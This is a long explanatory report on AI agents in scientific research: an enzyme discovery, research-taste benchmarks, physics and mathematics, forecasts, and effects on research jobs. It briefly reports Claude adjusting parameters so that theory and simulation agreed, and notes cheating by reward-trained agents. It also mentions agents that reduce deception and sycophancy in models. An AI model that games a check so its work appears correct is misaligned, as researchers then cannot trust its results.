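A biological finding from September 2026 looks more like open-ended discovery, and it is harder to say who made it. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a previously unknown system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. The system has a pattern of repeated DNA, as does CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists first noticed by its unusual repeats and later turned into a tool for editing genes.

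*AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (张, 2026) describes how about 950 Claude agents searched for reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents worked in parallel for 21 hours after a single prompt and narrowed nearly 200,000 of these enzymes to about 3,500 candidates and then to 20. One agent found a row of regularly spaced repeats in the raw DNA beside an odd enzyme. It compared them with known families, searched the literature and passed the case on for human review.

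Anthropic's biologists then showed in the laboratory that the repeats are active and produce a set of short RNAs. Nobody yet knows what the system does. Feng Zhang of MIT, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, reviewed the material and called it an exciting example of AI agents contributing to biological discovery.

Descriptions of the agents' role vary. Anthropic wrote that Claude had worked "with only high-level direction from our scientists", and the technical paper by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues is titled *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. Bassi wrote in Smithsonian that the AI had made the discovery mostly on its own (*Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, 2026). A Reuters report in the Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System* (2026), used the more cautious "helped discover".

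Part of the disagreement is about which contributions to count. Yoon and colleagues chose the enzyme family and built the harness. They already knew that bacterial reverse transcriptases often come with a partner protein and RNAs, which made the family a promising place to look. People also did the laboratory work. The agents' main contribution was to notice something strange that nobody had told them to look for. Yoon and colleagues report that the session transcripts show an agent recognising the repeats directly from the DNA sequence.

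The biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre raised a different doubt, asking whether Claude had reached the result by its own reasoning or partly from his team's work. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* reports that Mestre's team at the University of Copenhagen had studied the same system for four years without publishing. The team had used Claude regularly for the past three years and had given it important findings.

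Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of the system, that it hadn't trained Claude on users' inputs, and that its molecular biologists had no access to such records. Mestre also worried that the team's research could be used to train future versions of the model. The announcement was still causing controversy in October, as Hunt (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

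Outsiders could tell how much guidance the agents had if they could read the complete transcripts and instructions. Only Anthropic's training records could rule out that the Copenhagen findings had reached the model. If Anthropic is right on both points, the agents independently found something that a specialist team had also found and thought worth years of study. That would be good evidence that the agents can spot interesting anomalies, even though they weren't the first to see this one.

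### When success is a number

Agents need less supervision when they can measure whether they have succeeded. In protein design, for example, researchers want a molecule that binds to a chosen target, and a laboratory test shows whether it does. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes an effort to design proteins for 15 targets with minimal human involvement after the first prompt. With two different models, more than 20% of the designs worked. The success rate for individual targets ranged from zero to 90%, so the overall average is a poor guide to whether the method would work on a new target.

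Research on AI often has this property, because an agent can change a model, run a test and see the score within hours. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes agents at Anthropic that worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

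That is a stronger result than matching a known answer, since the agents had to find methods that worked better than the experts' suggestions. But it depends on people understanding the failures in advance. Someone had already decided that sycophancy was a problem and how to measure it. With a good measure, an agent can try many ideas, most of them bad, and keep the best. Schwartz criticizes some earlier "AI scientist" systems on related grounds, because they ran hundreds or thousands of trials and then defined the best one as interesting.

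A measure can also mislead. In Schwartz's project, agreement between theory and simulation was supposed to indicate that the calculation was right, but Claude adjusted the parameters to make them agree. Fleming and colleagues mention cheating as a known problem with agents trained on tasks with checkable rewards. Cheating is harder in protein design, because success depends on whether the molecule binds.

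### Which stages still need a person?

The table compares the stages of a research project across these cases and the calculations by Chandra and colleagues.

| Stage | What agents have done without help | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Picked out an unusual enzyme within a family that people had chosen | Chose the topic and the data |
| Planning the work | Planned standard particle-physics measurements | Wrote down the field's methods and conventions |
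| Calculation and data analysis | Solved well-posed problems in theoretical physics, analysed archived collider data, searched DNA databases and tested methods in AI research | Stepped in when the method itself was wrong |
| Laboratory work | None in these cases | Tested whether the enzyme system was active |
| Checking | Found many coding and statistical errors | Found the wrong central formula and judged whether results were credible |
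| Writing | Produced complete drafts and reports | Corrected them and took responsibility |

The evidence that AI can work unsupervised is strongest for calculations whose answers can be checked and for AI research with a good measure of success. In experimental particle physics, agents have carried out nearly every step of standard measurements on old data, but they haven't yet produced a new result that other physicists have confirmed. In biology, the search was largely automatic, but the function of the enzyme system is still unknown. The evidence from astronomy is older and weaker, and comes from beginners using chatbots.

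Agents can also do much of the checking, and adding reviewers with different instructions seems to help. But models sometimes make the same mistake, as all three did in Schwartz's calculation. His project gives a rough idea of how long the remaining human work takes. Claude's first pass through the tasks took two and a half hours, and the first complete draft took three days. Getting the results right took about another week, and for most of that week the slowest part was a professor working out what was wrong.

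## Which parts of research can AI not yet do, and how long will that last?

AI agents are still worse than experienced researchers at choosing what to work on and at judging results that nobody can check against a known answer. Better models could close both gaps within a few years, though nobody has good evidence of how fast. Experiments are a different limit, because they depend on people, money and instruments that can take decades to build. Scientists' own rules also require a person to take responsibility for the result, though scientists could change those rules.

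### Choosing a question worth asking

When Chandra and colleagues asked agents to come up with new physics problems, the agents concentrated on details that a physicist might well find uninteresting. Physicists don't fully agree on what makes a problem interesting, but they share a rough sense of it, which the agents didn't seem to have in October 2026. The team based this judgment on their own experience and on conversations. They couldn't quantify it, and they acknowledged that other researchers might have seen something different.

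Most measurements of taste come from AI research, where experiments are quick and cheap. *TastyBench*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes strategic taste (choosing which problem to work on) from tactical taste (choosing how to approach it).

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested the tactical kind in *TasteVal*. They wrote eight AI research problems, such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Every solution got a numerical score. The model under test described an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent wrote the program, ran it and reported the results. The model then chose the next experiment, repeating this until it had used 40 hours of computing on a single chip or five days had passed. Everyone had the same coding agent, so programming skill made little difference.

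At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, without AI help in designing experiments. The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn took the best expert attempt on each problem and asked how much computing the model needed to match it. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and the model needed 20, the model's multiplier was 2.

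Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it was probably better than the best of these experts, but the size of its lead is very uncertain. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, including salary.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something closer to strategic taste. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 short proposals for research on AI safety. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. For each pair, a model passed if it preferred the same proposal as the researcher.

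The best model, Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for other human researchers. Most other models scored close to chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at general agent tasks.

### Why the two tests of taste disagree

Both results can be true because the tests measure different skills. In TasteVal, somebody else has already chosen the problem and defined success, and a model can try a bad idea, get a low score and try something else. In TASTE, it has to choose between two proposals without running anything.

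The tests also define a right answer differently. A TasteVal score depends on how well a solution works, while the right answer in TASTE is a researcher's opinion. Nobody carried out the TASTE proposals to see who was right, so a model could disagree with the researchers and still have better judgement.

The researchers' opinions weren't very stable either. Baig and colleagues found that before the discussions, researchers' preferences matched each other's only 53% of the time. The 77% figure is for pairs the team had chosen as clear-cut. A reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong calculated that each researcher spent about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and pointed out that the models couldn't search the web.

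Some of Fable 5's mistakes also had a mundane cause. Each proposal answered a short prompt, and the models often focused on how well it did so, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts. This implies that it agreed on only about 4 of the 18 pairs whose proposals came from the same prompt, which is much worse than guessing. On the 74 pairs, its gap to the researchers was closer to 10 points than 17.

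Models also do worse than people on other tests of strategic taste, though. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers that people in the same fields published in 2026. The models found the general directions a field took but rarely the specific approaches. This comparison counts a truly original proposal as a miss, but when experts reviewed proposals without knowing who had written them, they gave the lowest ratings to the AI ideas that no human paper shared.

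*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave six models seven recent papers on language processing and asked them to propose small experiments that could show whether a larger study was worthwhile. Another agent then tried to run every experiment, including the ones the models had ranked last. AI reviewers judged 194 of the 415 experiments to be sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way, and about 5% of all the experiments opened a new direction.

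The models were worse at picking their best ideas than at producing good ones. Their top choice was the most valuable experiment more often than a random pick would be, but Kanke found no evidence that it beat taking the first experiment they listed. AI models also reviewed the proposals, and these reviewers may share some blind spots with the models that wrote them.

Practice inside the AI companies supports this. Kanke cites a 2026 risk assessment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, which found no evidence that any of four leading labs relied on agents to set their research agendas. These labs have the strongest models and would benefit from using them for any task the models can do well.

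It is hard to say how long this will last, because strategic taste has no reliable trend line yet. TASTE has 92 pairs, so a model's score could be off by about 10 points in either direction. The trend in tactical taste is clearer. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier on TasteVal has doubled about every three months, which means they are reaching good solutions faster. Their final scores, regardless of computing time, have improved more slowly, doubling about every 15 months since 2023.

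### Changing direction when stuck

Problems often turn out to be too hard. A theorist who can't calculate something for real quarks, for example, may try a simplified theory that keeps the interesting feature. Chandra and colleagues found that AI agents weren't good at replacing a problem with an easier one that was just as interesting. Choosing the easier problem also takes taste, because most of the easier problems aren't worth solving.

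Jaffe and Sherburn saw something similar when they read the records of their runs. Fable 5.1 rarely gave up on an idea halfway through an experiment, and when it did cancel an experiment, the reason was usually a bug. It tended to bundle several changes into one experiment, while the human experts usually changed one thing at a time.

None of the 540 classified AI solutions contained a component that was new to the literature. The experts didn't invent anything either, so this isn't strong evidence that models can't invent. Of the experts' solutions, 72% combined published techniques, 20% tuned a known recipe and 8% modified an existing component. Forty hours of computing may be too little time for a new idea to pay off.

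Some evidence suggests the weakness is temporary. After 30 of the 40 hours, 43% of Fable 5.1's runs still found an improvement, compared with 21% for the older GPT-5. The harness also matters. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while experiments ran, it began to write down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment early. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, but the uncertainty range included no gain.

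Results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules players must work out by trial and error, show how quickly AI can overcome this kind of barrier. When the games came out, every leading model scored below 1%, according to R&D World. The organisers expected even a model that could solve a game to need many more moves than a person. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, released in September 2026, matched human efficiency. With OpenAI software that preserved its earlier reasoning, it used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed.

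A game still has a fixed way to win, whereas a stuck researcher may have to decide that the goal was wrong. None of these tests measured whether AI can do that.

### Instruments, beam time and slow data

AI has changed theory faster than experiment. The Yale particle physicist Sarah Demers said in Quanta Magazine's *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures* (2026) that the fastest changes in her field were in theory, where new models were greatly speeding up calculations.

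Experimental physicists need equipment, and the largest machines take a very long time to build. *Is Particle Physics Dead, Dying, or Just Hard?* (Wolchover, 2026) describes a proposed European collider in a 91-kilometre tunnel. Member countries won't formally approve or fund it before 2028, and it would not collide protons until late in the century. A proposed American collider for muons, which are heavier relatives of electrons, would take about 30 years and cost $10 billion to $20 billion.

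Even then, new colliders might not find anything new. Adam Falkowski, a particle physicist in Paris, told Wolchover that there were no hints of anything within reach of the next collider. An AI agent might design a better magnet for it, but can't approve the funding or dig the tunnel.

Smaller experiments also involve waiting, because many physicists depend on shared facilities such as telescopes, neutron sources and X-ray sources. They apply months ahead for a few days of observing or beam time, and a committee turns many of them down. If a sample is bad or a detector breaks during those days, the group may have to apply again.

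Data can also take years to accumulate, and faster analysis would not make an accelerator produce collisions any sooner. Particle physicists often look for rare events, and the random part of the uncertainty shrinks only with the square root of the number of events, so halving it takes four times as much data. In the agents' Higgs measurement with old CMS data, the uncertainty was 1.13 times the predicted rate. If all of that were random, cutting it to a tenth would take about 100 times as much data.

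Wolchover reports that pattern-recognition AI now classifies collisions at the Large Hadron Collider more accurately than the older, human-made algorithms, so physicists can make more precise measurements from the same number of collisions.

Another way to save time is to predict what an experiment will show and skip it if the answer is clear. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 AI experiments. The best models' accuracy was about halfway between what you would get by repeating the last score and the best that random variation allows. If the trend continues, they will have covered 90% of that distance by October 2030. Such predictions would help less in fundamental physics, where people often build a machine because existing theory can't tell them what it will find.

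Robots have removed some of the waiting in chemistry and materials science. In 2020 a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool carried out 688 experiments in eight days to find a better catalyst. In 2023 researchers at the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported that it had made dozens of new inorganic compounds in 17 days. Software chose the recipes and interpreted the X-ray measurements. Outside chemists who re-examined the data argued that the lab had not made any new materials. The robots had mixed and heated the powders well enough, but the software's interpretation of the measurements was unreliable.

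These laboratories suit experiments that take hours, use standard equipment and can be repeated many times. A group building a one-off dark-matter detector gets much less from them. The time needed to build large instruments and collect rare data seems the most likely of these limits to last beyond 2040.

### Checking a result without an answer key

Mathematicians faced this problem in February 2026, when the First Proof challenge gave entrants a week to have their AI models solve ten research-level questions (Quanta Magazine, *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026). In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt estimates that the models solved about eight between them, but says they also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Somebody had to read those pages to find the correct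 proofs.

Writing proofs in Lean reduces the work of checking them, although a person still has to confirm that the Lean statement means what mathematicians intended. Physics has only a partial equivalent. A calculation can follow from its assumptions and still be wrong about the world because those assumptions don't apply. A proof checker can't detect this kind of error.

Agents are useful checkers when they can redo the work. Astra, for example, exposed errors in experts' solutions to the 50 physics problems. Agents are less reliable at judging whether an approach makes sense. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell sound machine-learning proposals from unsound ones, using 1,099 proposals reconstructed from conference submissions. According to Kanke's summary, the models were strongly biased towards approval.

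Models also skip some basic checks. The strongest experts in TasteVal first measured how much a score varied by chance, and later ignored improvements smaller than this. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated experiments to measure this variation. A harness could make it do so, which suggests that this gap won't last long.

Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the score on four of their problems, which is closer to ordinary research. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. Both models built their own tests instead. Opus 5.0 often used public data that resembled what it expected the hidden test to contain, while Opus 4.5 mostly reused its training data and often got misleading results. With only four problems, the drops could be due to chance. The experts could see the score when they worked, so nobody knows how much worse they would have done without it.

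In November, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, but its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real office tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

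### Taking responsibility for a claim

Agents wrote code for Chandra and colleagues' study, analysed the results and helped prepare the paper. But the paper names the people who drafted it and says they are accountable for its text. An agent has no reputation or career to lose if someone finds a mistake, but those people would have to explain and correct it, and their reputations might suffer.

Better models alone won't remove this barrier, because it concerns who is accountable for results rather than what AI can do. Scientists could decide to remove it. For example, a journal might accept a computer-checked proof without a human guarantor, or an AI company might agree to take responsibility for its model's results. Physicists are still working out their rules, and Demers is leading the American Physical Society's effort to write a policy statement on AI.

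In the meantime, a signature makes a paper more trustworthy only to the extent that the signer understands the work. Schwartz could take responsibility for Claude's paper because he had spent two weeks finding its errors. If a physicist signs 20 papers a year without being able to check them, there is still someone to blame, but readers have little extra reason to believe the results. The requirement for a human signature could therefore last for decades and still leave work for very few people.

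### Three forecasts and their best arguments

Jared Kaplan, a theoretical physicist who co-founded Anthropic, has made the boldest specific forecast. In *Human Level AI by 2030?*, a talk at CERN, Kaplan (2024) argued that AI could plausibly be better than people at theoretical physics research by the end of the decade. In January 2026 he told Wolchover that there was about a 50% chance that AI would mostly replace theoretical physicists in "two or three years", or between early 2028 and early 2029. By then, he said, it would be writing papers as good as those of Edward Witten or Nima Arkani-Hamed with little help.

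His best argument is the speed of progress. The best agent's near-perfect score on the 50 physics problems came only ten months after Schwartz's closely supervised calculation. On TasteVal, the best model's multiplier rose from 0.03 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2026. If judgement now improves as calculation did, AI could get much better at it within three years.

The forecast depends on that "if", and Kaplan's company sells the models. Cari Cesarotti, a postdoc at CERN, told Wolchover that she was sceptical and notices the chatbots' mistakes. A reply on the physics blog 4gravitons, titled *The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological*, disputed the premise.

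Schwartz's own forecast is only slightly slower. In March he told a meeting of the American Physical Society that language models would surpass human intelligence in five years, according to *Is ‘vibe physics’ the future?* (Chua, 2026). He argued that models were growing about tenfold each year while people were not getting much smarter. This is weak support for a date, because he measured intelligence by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and a model with ten times as many isn't ten times as intelligent.

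His argument for the general direction was better. Human brains didn't evolve to do physics, and machines can hold more in memory and handle more complicated equations than people can. Some of the deepest problems may be beyond people in the way that chess is beyond cats. If so, AI could eventually do physics that no person can, but the argument gives no basis for predicting when.

At the same session, Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, replied that language models give the consensus answer to hard questions, while good physicists give a different one. Kanke's study offers some support, since for one paper all eight setups using larger models wrote down the same experiment first. The counterexample that overturned the long-standing Jacobian conjecture is evidence against his view. Ginsberg and Schwartz both thought AI might learn to ask good questions within the next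 decade.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a transformative technology, but argue that its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the technology improves. Kapoor said in November that he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America.

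The best argument that AI will lag in open-ended work comes from how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well for programs and proofs because a computer can check thousands of attempts. But the value of a new research direction may take ten years to become clear, and even then it depends partly on how many other people followed it. METR's November results fit this explanation.

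Some skill probably carries over from checkable tasks to open-ended ones. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that the rapid gains on TasteVal may be a by-product of general progress, because labs might not yet be training directly for the ability it tests. But TasteVal's problems all have a score, so the gains are weak evidence of progress on work that has no score.

When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, a published forecasting model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. The three-month doubling is based on models released over less than a year, and the calculation assumes that taste in the most advanced AI research improves as fast as it does on eight small problems.

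### How earlier predictions turned out

Early in 2026, a high-school student asked Martin Hairer, a Fields medalist, whether AI would make mathematicians useless. Hairer answered that mathematics was "actually quite 'safe'", according to The Star's *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article from February. He said language models were good at made-up problems, but he had not seen one come up with a genuinely new idea.

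The part about made-up problems was out of date within months. Hairer helped organise First Proof, which posed ten questions from unpublished research. The best public systems struggled with many of them in the organisers' first trials, but the entrants' models then solved most of them. By September, AI had also settled the Navier–Stokes problem.

His remark about new ideas is harder to judge, because mathematicians have no agreed test for what counts as a new idea. Lauren Williams of Harvard, another organiser, divides research into three parts: finding a big question, developing a framework that breaks it into smaller questions, and solving them. First Proof tested only the last part. The Navier–Stokes proof probably needed the second part as well, but people had supplied the big question. Later in the year, Hairer told The Washington Post that "everybody's impressed", but that it took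 a lot of effort to be sure an AI proof was right.

Lu and colleagues' doubts about AI in physics, which they repeated in March, went out of date just as fast. Some optimists, however, have overestimated AI. Many forecasts extend METR's chart of the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared such projections with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths projected from METR's chart were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Those from *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid progress, were more than 100 times too long.

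Real work is messier than benchmark tasks, so part of the difference may come from what each source counts as a task. But the gap also widened between June and October, which is hard to explain by definitions alone. Kaplan's forecast concerns this messier work, so 2028 or 2029 looks early. A decade, which Schwartz and Ginsberg suggested for asking good questions, is easier to believe.

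## If AI does more of the work, will there be fewer research jobs?

AI could take over most of the hours in a typical research project without reducing the number of research jobs, but only if researchers did many more projects and somebody paid for them. In publicly funded science, the number of jobs therefore depends mainly on the size of research budgets and on how funders divide them between people and computing. Beginners are at greater risk than their supervisors, because AI agents are best at the tasks that beginners do.

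### How many more projects would people need?

Total research employment is the number of projects times the human hours each one takes. If AI takes over a share *s* of those hours, employment stays the same only if the number of projects grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). For example, if AI takes over 60% of a project's 1,000 hours, people still work 400 hours on it, and there must be 2.5 times as many projects to keep employment the same.

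| Share of hours AI takes | Human hours left, out of 1,000 | Projects needed to keep all jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 800 | 1.25 times as many |
| 40% | 600 | 1.7 times |
| 60% | 400 | 2.5 times |
| 80% | 200 | 5 times |
| 90% | 100 | 10 times |
| 95% | 50 | 20 times |

As AI's share of the work, *s*, approaches 100%, the number of projects has to grow much faster to keep the same number of researchers employed. When the share rises from 20% to 40%, they need a third more projects, but when it rises from 90% to 95%, they need twice as many. Time spent checking the AI's work counts as human work. If an agent saves 700 hours of calculation on a 1,000-hour project and the group spends an extra 100 hours looking for its mistakes, *s* is 0.6.

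The same formula limits how much faster a project can go. Even if AI did its 60% instantly, the other 400 hours of work would remain, so the same people could finish at most 2.5 times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after a 1967 result about computers with many processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to people working with AI, treating the new and unfamiliar part of a task as the part people still do. At that maximum speed, a group that starts another project whenever it finishes one would complete 2.5 times as many with the same staff, which is exactly the growth it needs to keep all its jobs.

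But a shortage of equipment can prevent that growth. If a telescope supplies enough data for only 50 projects a year, astronomers can't do 125, however fast they work. With the number of projects stuck at 50, a 60% fall in the human hours per project means a 60% fall in total employment. So a bottleneck protects researchers' jobs only when it is work that still requires people.

Equipment could become the main limit in biology. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) considers optimistic upper limits of about a 100-fold speedup for thinking tasks and a 25-fold speedup for physical ones. If a project's time was originally split equally between the two, it would go 40 times faster overall, and physical work would take up 80% of the remaining time.

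None of these limits is fixed, because AI can do a growing share of the work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that AI research could accelerate despite hard-to-automate tasks if automation advances quickly enough, but concedes that there is little data on which tasks will stay hard. Faster automation would also mean that research has to expand more to keep the same number of researchers employed. If AI took over 99% of the hours on each project, there would have to be 100 times as many projects.

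### Who pays for the extra science?

In an ordinary market, demand can grow when costs fall. If AI makes software cheaper to write, customers may order so much more of it that programmers have more work than before. This can also happen to physicists in companies, since a firm may expand its research when each project costs less.

Most basic science has no customers who buy more when the price falls. A legislature sets the budget, and agencies, universities and laboratories divide it. For a fixed budget, the number of jobs is the budget minus the cost of computing, divided by the cost of one researcher. A budget of $10 million pays for 100 researchers at $100,000 each, or 80 if a fifth of the money goes to computing.

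The share of work that AI can do isn't in that formula, and it affects jobs only through the decisions funders and managers make in response. Suppose each project used to take one person two years, so 100 people completed 50 projects a year. With AI doing 60% of the work, a project takes 0.8 years, and 80 people complete 100 a year. The funder could then do any of the following while still spending a fifth of the money on computing.

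| Funder's decision | Budget | Researchers | Projects per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $10 million | 100 | 50 |
| Keep the budget | $10 million | 80 | 100 |
| Pay for as much science as before | $5 million | 40 | 50 |
| Double the budget, because each project is cheaper | $20 million | 160 | 200 |

The technology is the same in the last three rows, but the number of jobs varies by a factor of four.

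A fifth is a large share to spend on computing at present prices. The particle-physics agents described earlier ran on a $200-a-month subscription. If every researcher had one, it would cost $2,400 per person a year, and the original $10 million would still pay for about 97 people. For groups that build their own agents, the necessary access can cost substantially more than a subscription, according to Fleming and colleagues.

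Real researchers also cost more than $100,000 once a grant has paid for overheads, travel and equipment. According to slides by the US Department of Energy (2026), 35% of its $1.235 billion budget for high-energy physics goes to research, 32% to operating facilities, and 33% to construction and other projects. The programme supports 1,003 scientists with doctorates and 448 graduate students. If the research money pays for all of them, the average is about $297,000 per person, and moving a fifth of the research money to computing would remove funding for about 290 people.

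### An economic model of the laboratory

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, asks how a laboratory should divide a fixed budget between machines and people to make the fastest progress. The answer depends on the share of tasks that machines can do, how much more work a dollar buys from a machine than from a person, and the strength of the bottlenecks, meaning how far extra work on one task can make up for a shortage on another.

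The table applies Jones's formula to the $10 million laboratory, using a middling value for the bottlenecks (θ = −1 in the model).

| Work per dollar, machine compared with person | Jobs if machines can do 60% of tasks | Jobs if machines can do 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 40 | 10 |
| 10 times as much | 68 | 26 |
| 100 times as much | 87 | 53 |
| 10,000 times as much | 99 | 92 |

Jobs fall most when machines are barely cheaper than the people they replace, because the laboratory then spends about as much on the automated tasks as it did when people did them. As machines get cheaper, it can spend less on those tasks and hire more people for the rest.

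Machines can already do some physics calculations very cheaply. A researcher who costs $100,000 a year costs about $400 per working day, while the best agent in Chandra and colleagues' tests cost $2.33 for a problem that might take an expert a day. A dollar buys more than 100 times as much of this work from the agent as from the researcher. If the same were true of all automated tasks, the laboratory would employ 87 people in the 60% case.

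If free machines did 60% of the tasks, the laboratory would make progress 6.25 times as fast as before. This exceeds the limit from Amdahl's law because, in this version of the model, a large amount of one kind of work partly makes up for a shortage of another. For example, running thousands of simulations might make up for choosing them less cleverly. If more of one kind of work couldn't make up for a shortage of another at all, the limit would again be 2.5.

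Economists disagree about how strong such bottlenecks are. Jones and Tonetti (a different Jones) call them "weak links". In their model of the whole US economy, every task is essential, and unlimited output of some tasks still leaves total output finite. They find that the tasks people still do keep growth slow even after most others are automated. They describe the work as very preliminary, partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate the pace of automation.

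The results for jobs also depend on Benjamin Jones's simplifying assumption that people are equally productive at every task. Under this assumption, a student who no longer has to write code could immediately choose research questions as well as the professor does. In reality, this takes years to learn. The results also depend on people still doing some of the tasks, because if machines could do every task more cheaply, the laboratory would have no reason to employ anyone.

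In this model, AI raises how much progress each dollar buys, which is the best economic argument for expecting more research jobs. If $10 million used to produce one useful battery material and now produces four, a government has a stronger case for spending $20 million. But the model takes the budget as given, so someone would still have to persuade the government to spend more.

### Beginners' tasks may go first

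Suppose a student and a postdoc spend 900 hours on a project and their professor spends 100. If AI takes over 600 hours of the junior researchers' coding, algebra and data cleaning, they have 300 hours of work left. To keep them both employed, the group would need three times as many projects, and the professor would have to find 300 hours instead of 100.

Professors who are already busy can't do that, so the number of projects might not grow even if there were money for more. Universities could get around this by letting more postdocs lead their own projects. Otherwise they may keep the professors, who still have plenty to do, and hire fewer people to work for them.

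*Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (Wang, 2025) models how AI affects demand for research assistants in economics, who often spend a few years working for a professor before applying for a doctorate. If AI mainly replaces their work, demand for assistants falls. If it mainly makes them more productive, small teams of very good assistants become more valuable. The model can't be used to predict which effect is larger, because that is one of its inputs.

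In this model, whom a professor hires also depends on the professor's goals. Some professors gain about as much from a tenth paper as from a first, so they automate the work and hire assistants to manage the automation. Others need a few outstanding papers, so they look for assistants who can contribute ideas. Theoretical physics has both kinds of professor, which suggests that two students with the same skills could have very different prospects depending on whose group they join.

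Wang also shows how higher productivity can fail to help anyone's career. Suppose 200 people apply for 20 doctoral places, and AI lets all of them submit work that only the best could have done before. There are still only 20 places, so each applicant needs better work for the same chance of getting in, and could be worse off despite being more productive.

Other researchers expect new tasks to replace many of the old ones. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) predicts some displacement but a larger change in what scientists do. They would spend more time checking AI results, designing tests, supervising automated laboratories and investigating failures. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes a system that produces machine-learning papers by itself. It warns that scientists' jobs are not immune, but expects such systems to work alongside people in the near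 term.

These predictions are plausible, but a list of new tasks is little help in estimating how many people would do them. Schwartz's experience suggests that a professor can check results far faster than a beginner, so more demand for checking could create more work for senior researchers but little for students.

### A few well-equipped groups

AI might also concentrate research money in fewer places. If the groups with the best AI produce the most papers, they may win the next round of grants and buy even better AI. This would happen only if access to computing is unequal and extra computing brings better results.

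There is some evidence of the first. A well-funded theory group might have one professor, one postdoc and several students, and Fleming and colleagues say that such a group can't afford large-scale computing. Even an ordinary subscription to a leading model can be a burden for a junior researcher paying for it personally. Free models that a university can run on its own computers cost less, but Fleming and colleagues say they are six months to a year behind the leading models and much less useful for theoretical physics.

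How much the extra computing helps depends on the problem. A small college could afford the kind of calculation in Chandra and colleagues' tests, or even the nine-loop amplitude. The Navier–Stokes proof cost about $15 million, enough to employ 150 people for a year at $100,000 each. Most university groups won't be able to compete for the most valued results in theory if those come from searches on that scale. But AI could help small groups catch up if asking a good question and running a cheap agent is enough, because a long calculation would no longer require a team of students.

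Shared computing would reduce the gap. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that governments may need to fund it through grants or subsidies. Fleming and colleagues want particle theorists to buy access together, as American specialists in lattice field theory (which simulates quarks on a grid) have done with supercomputers for more than two decades. Several of the proposers work at national laboratories that would run the shared services, so they have a stake in the proposal, but the lattice collaboration shows that it can work.

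### Would universities replace theorists?

Von Hippel argues on 4gravitons that even if Kaplan is right that AI will soon write papers as good as Witten's, universities wouldn't necessarily employ fewer theorists, because the people who fund physics don't simply try to get the most research for their money. They have separate budgets for hiring and equipment. Existing researchers influence which fields get new posts, and they favour the ones they find promising. Universities also want to hire people who can bring in grants, which an AI can't apply for.

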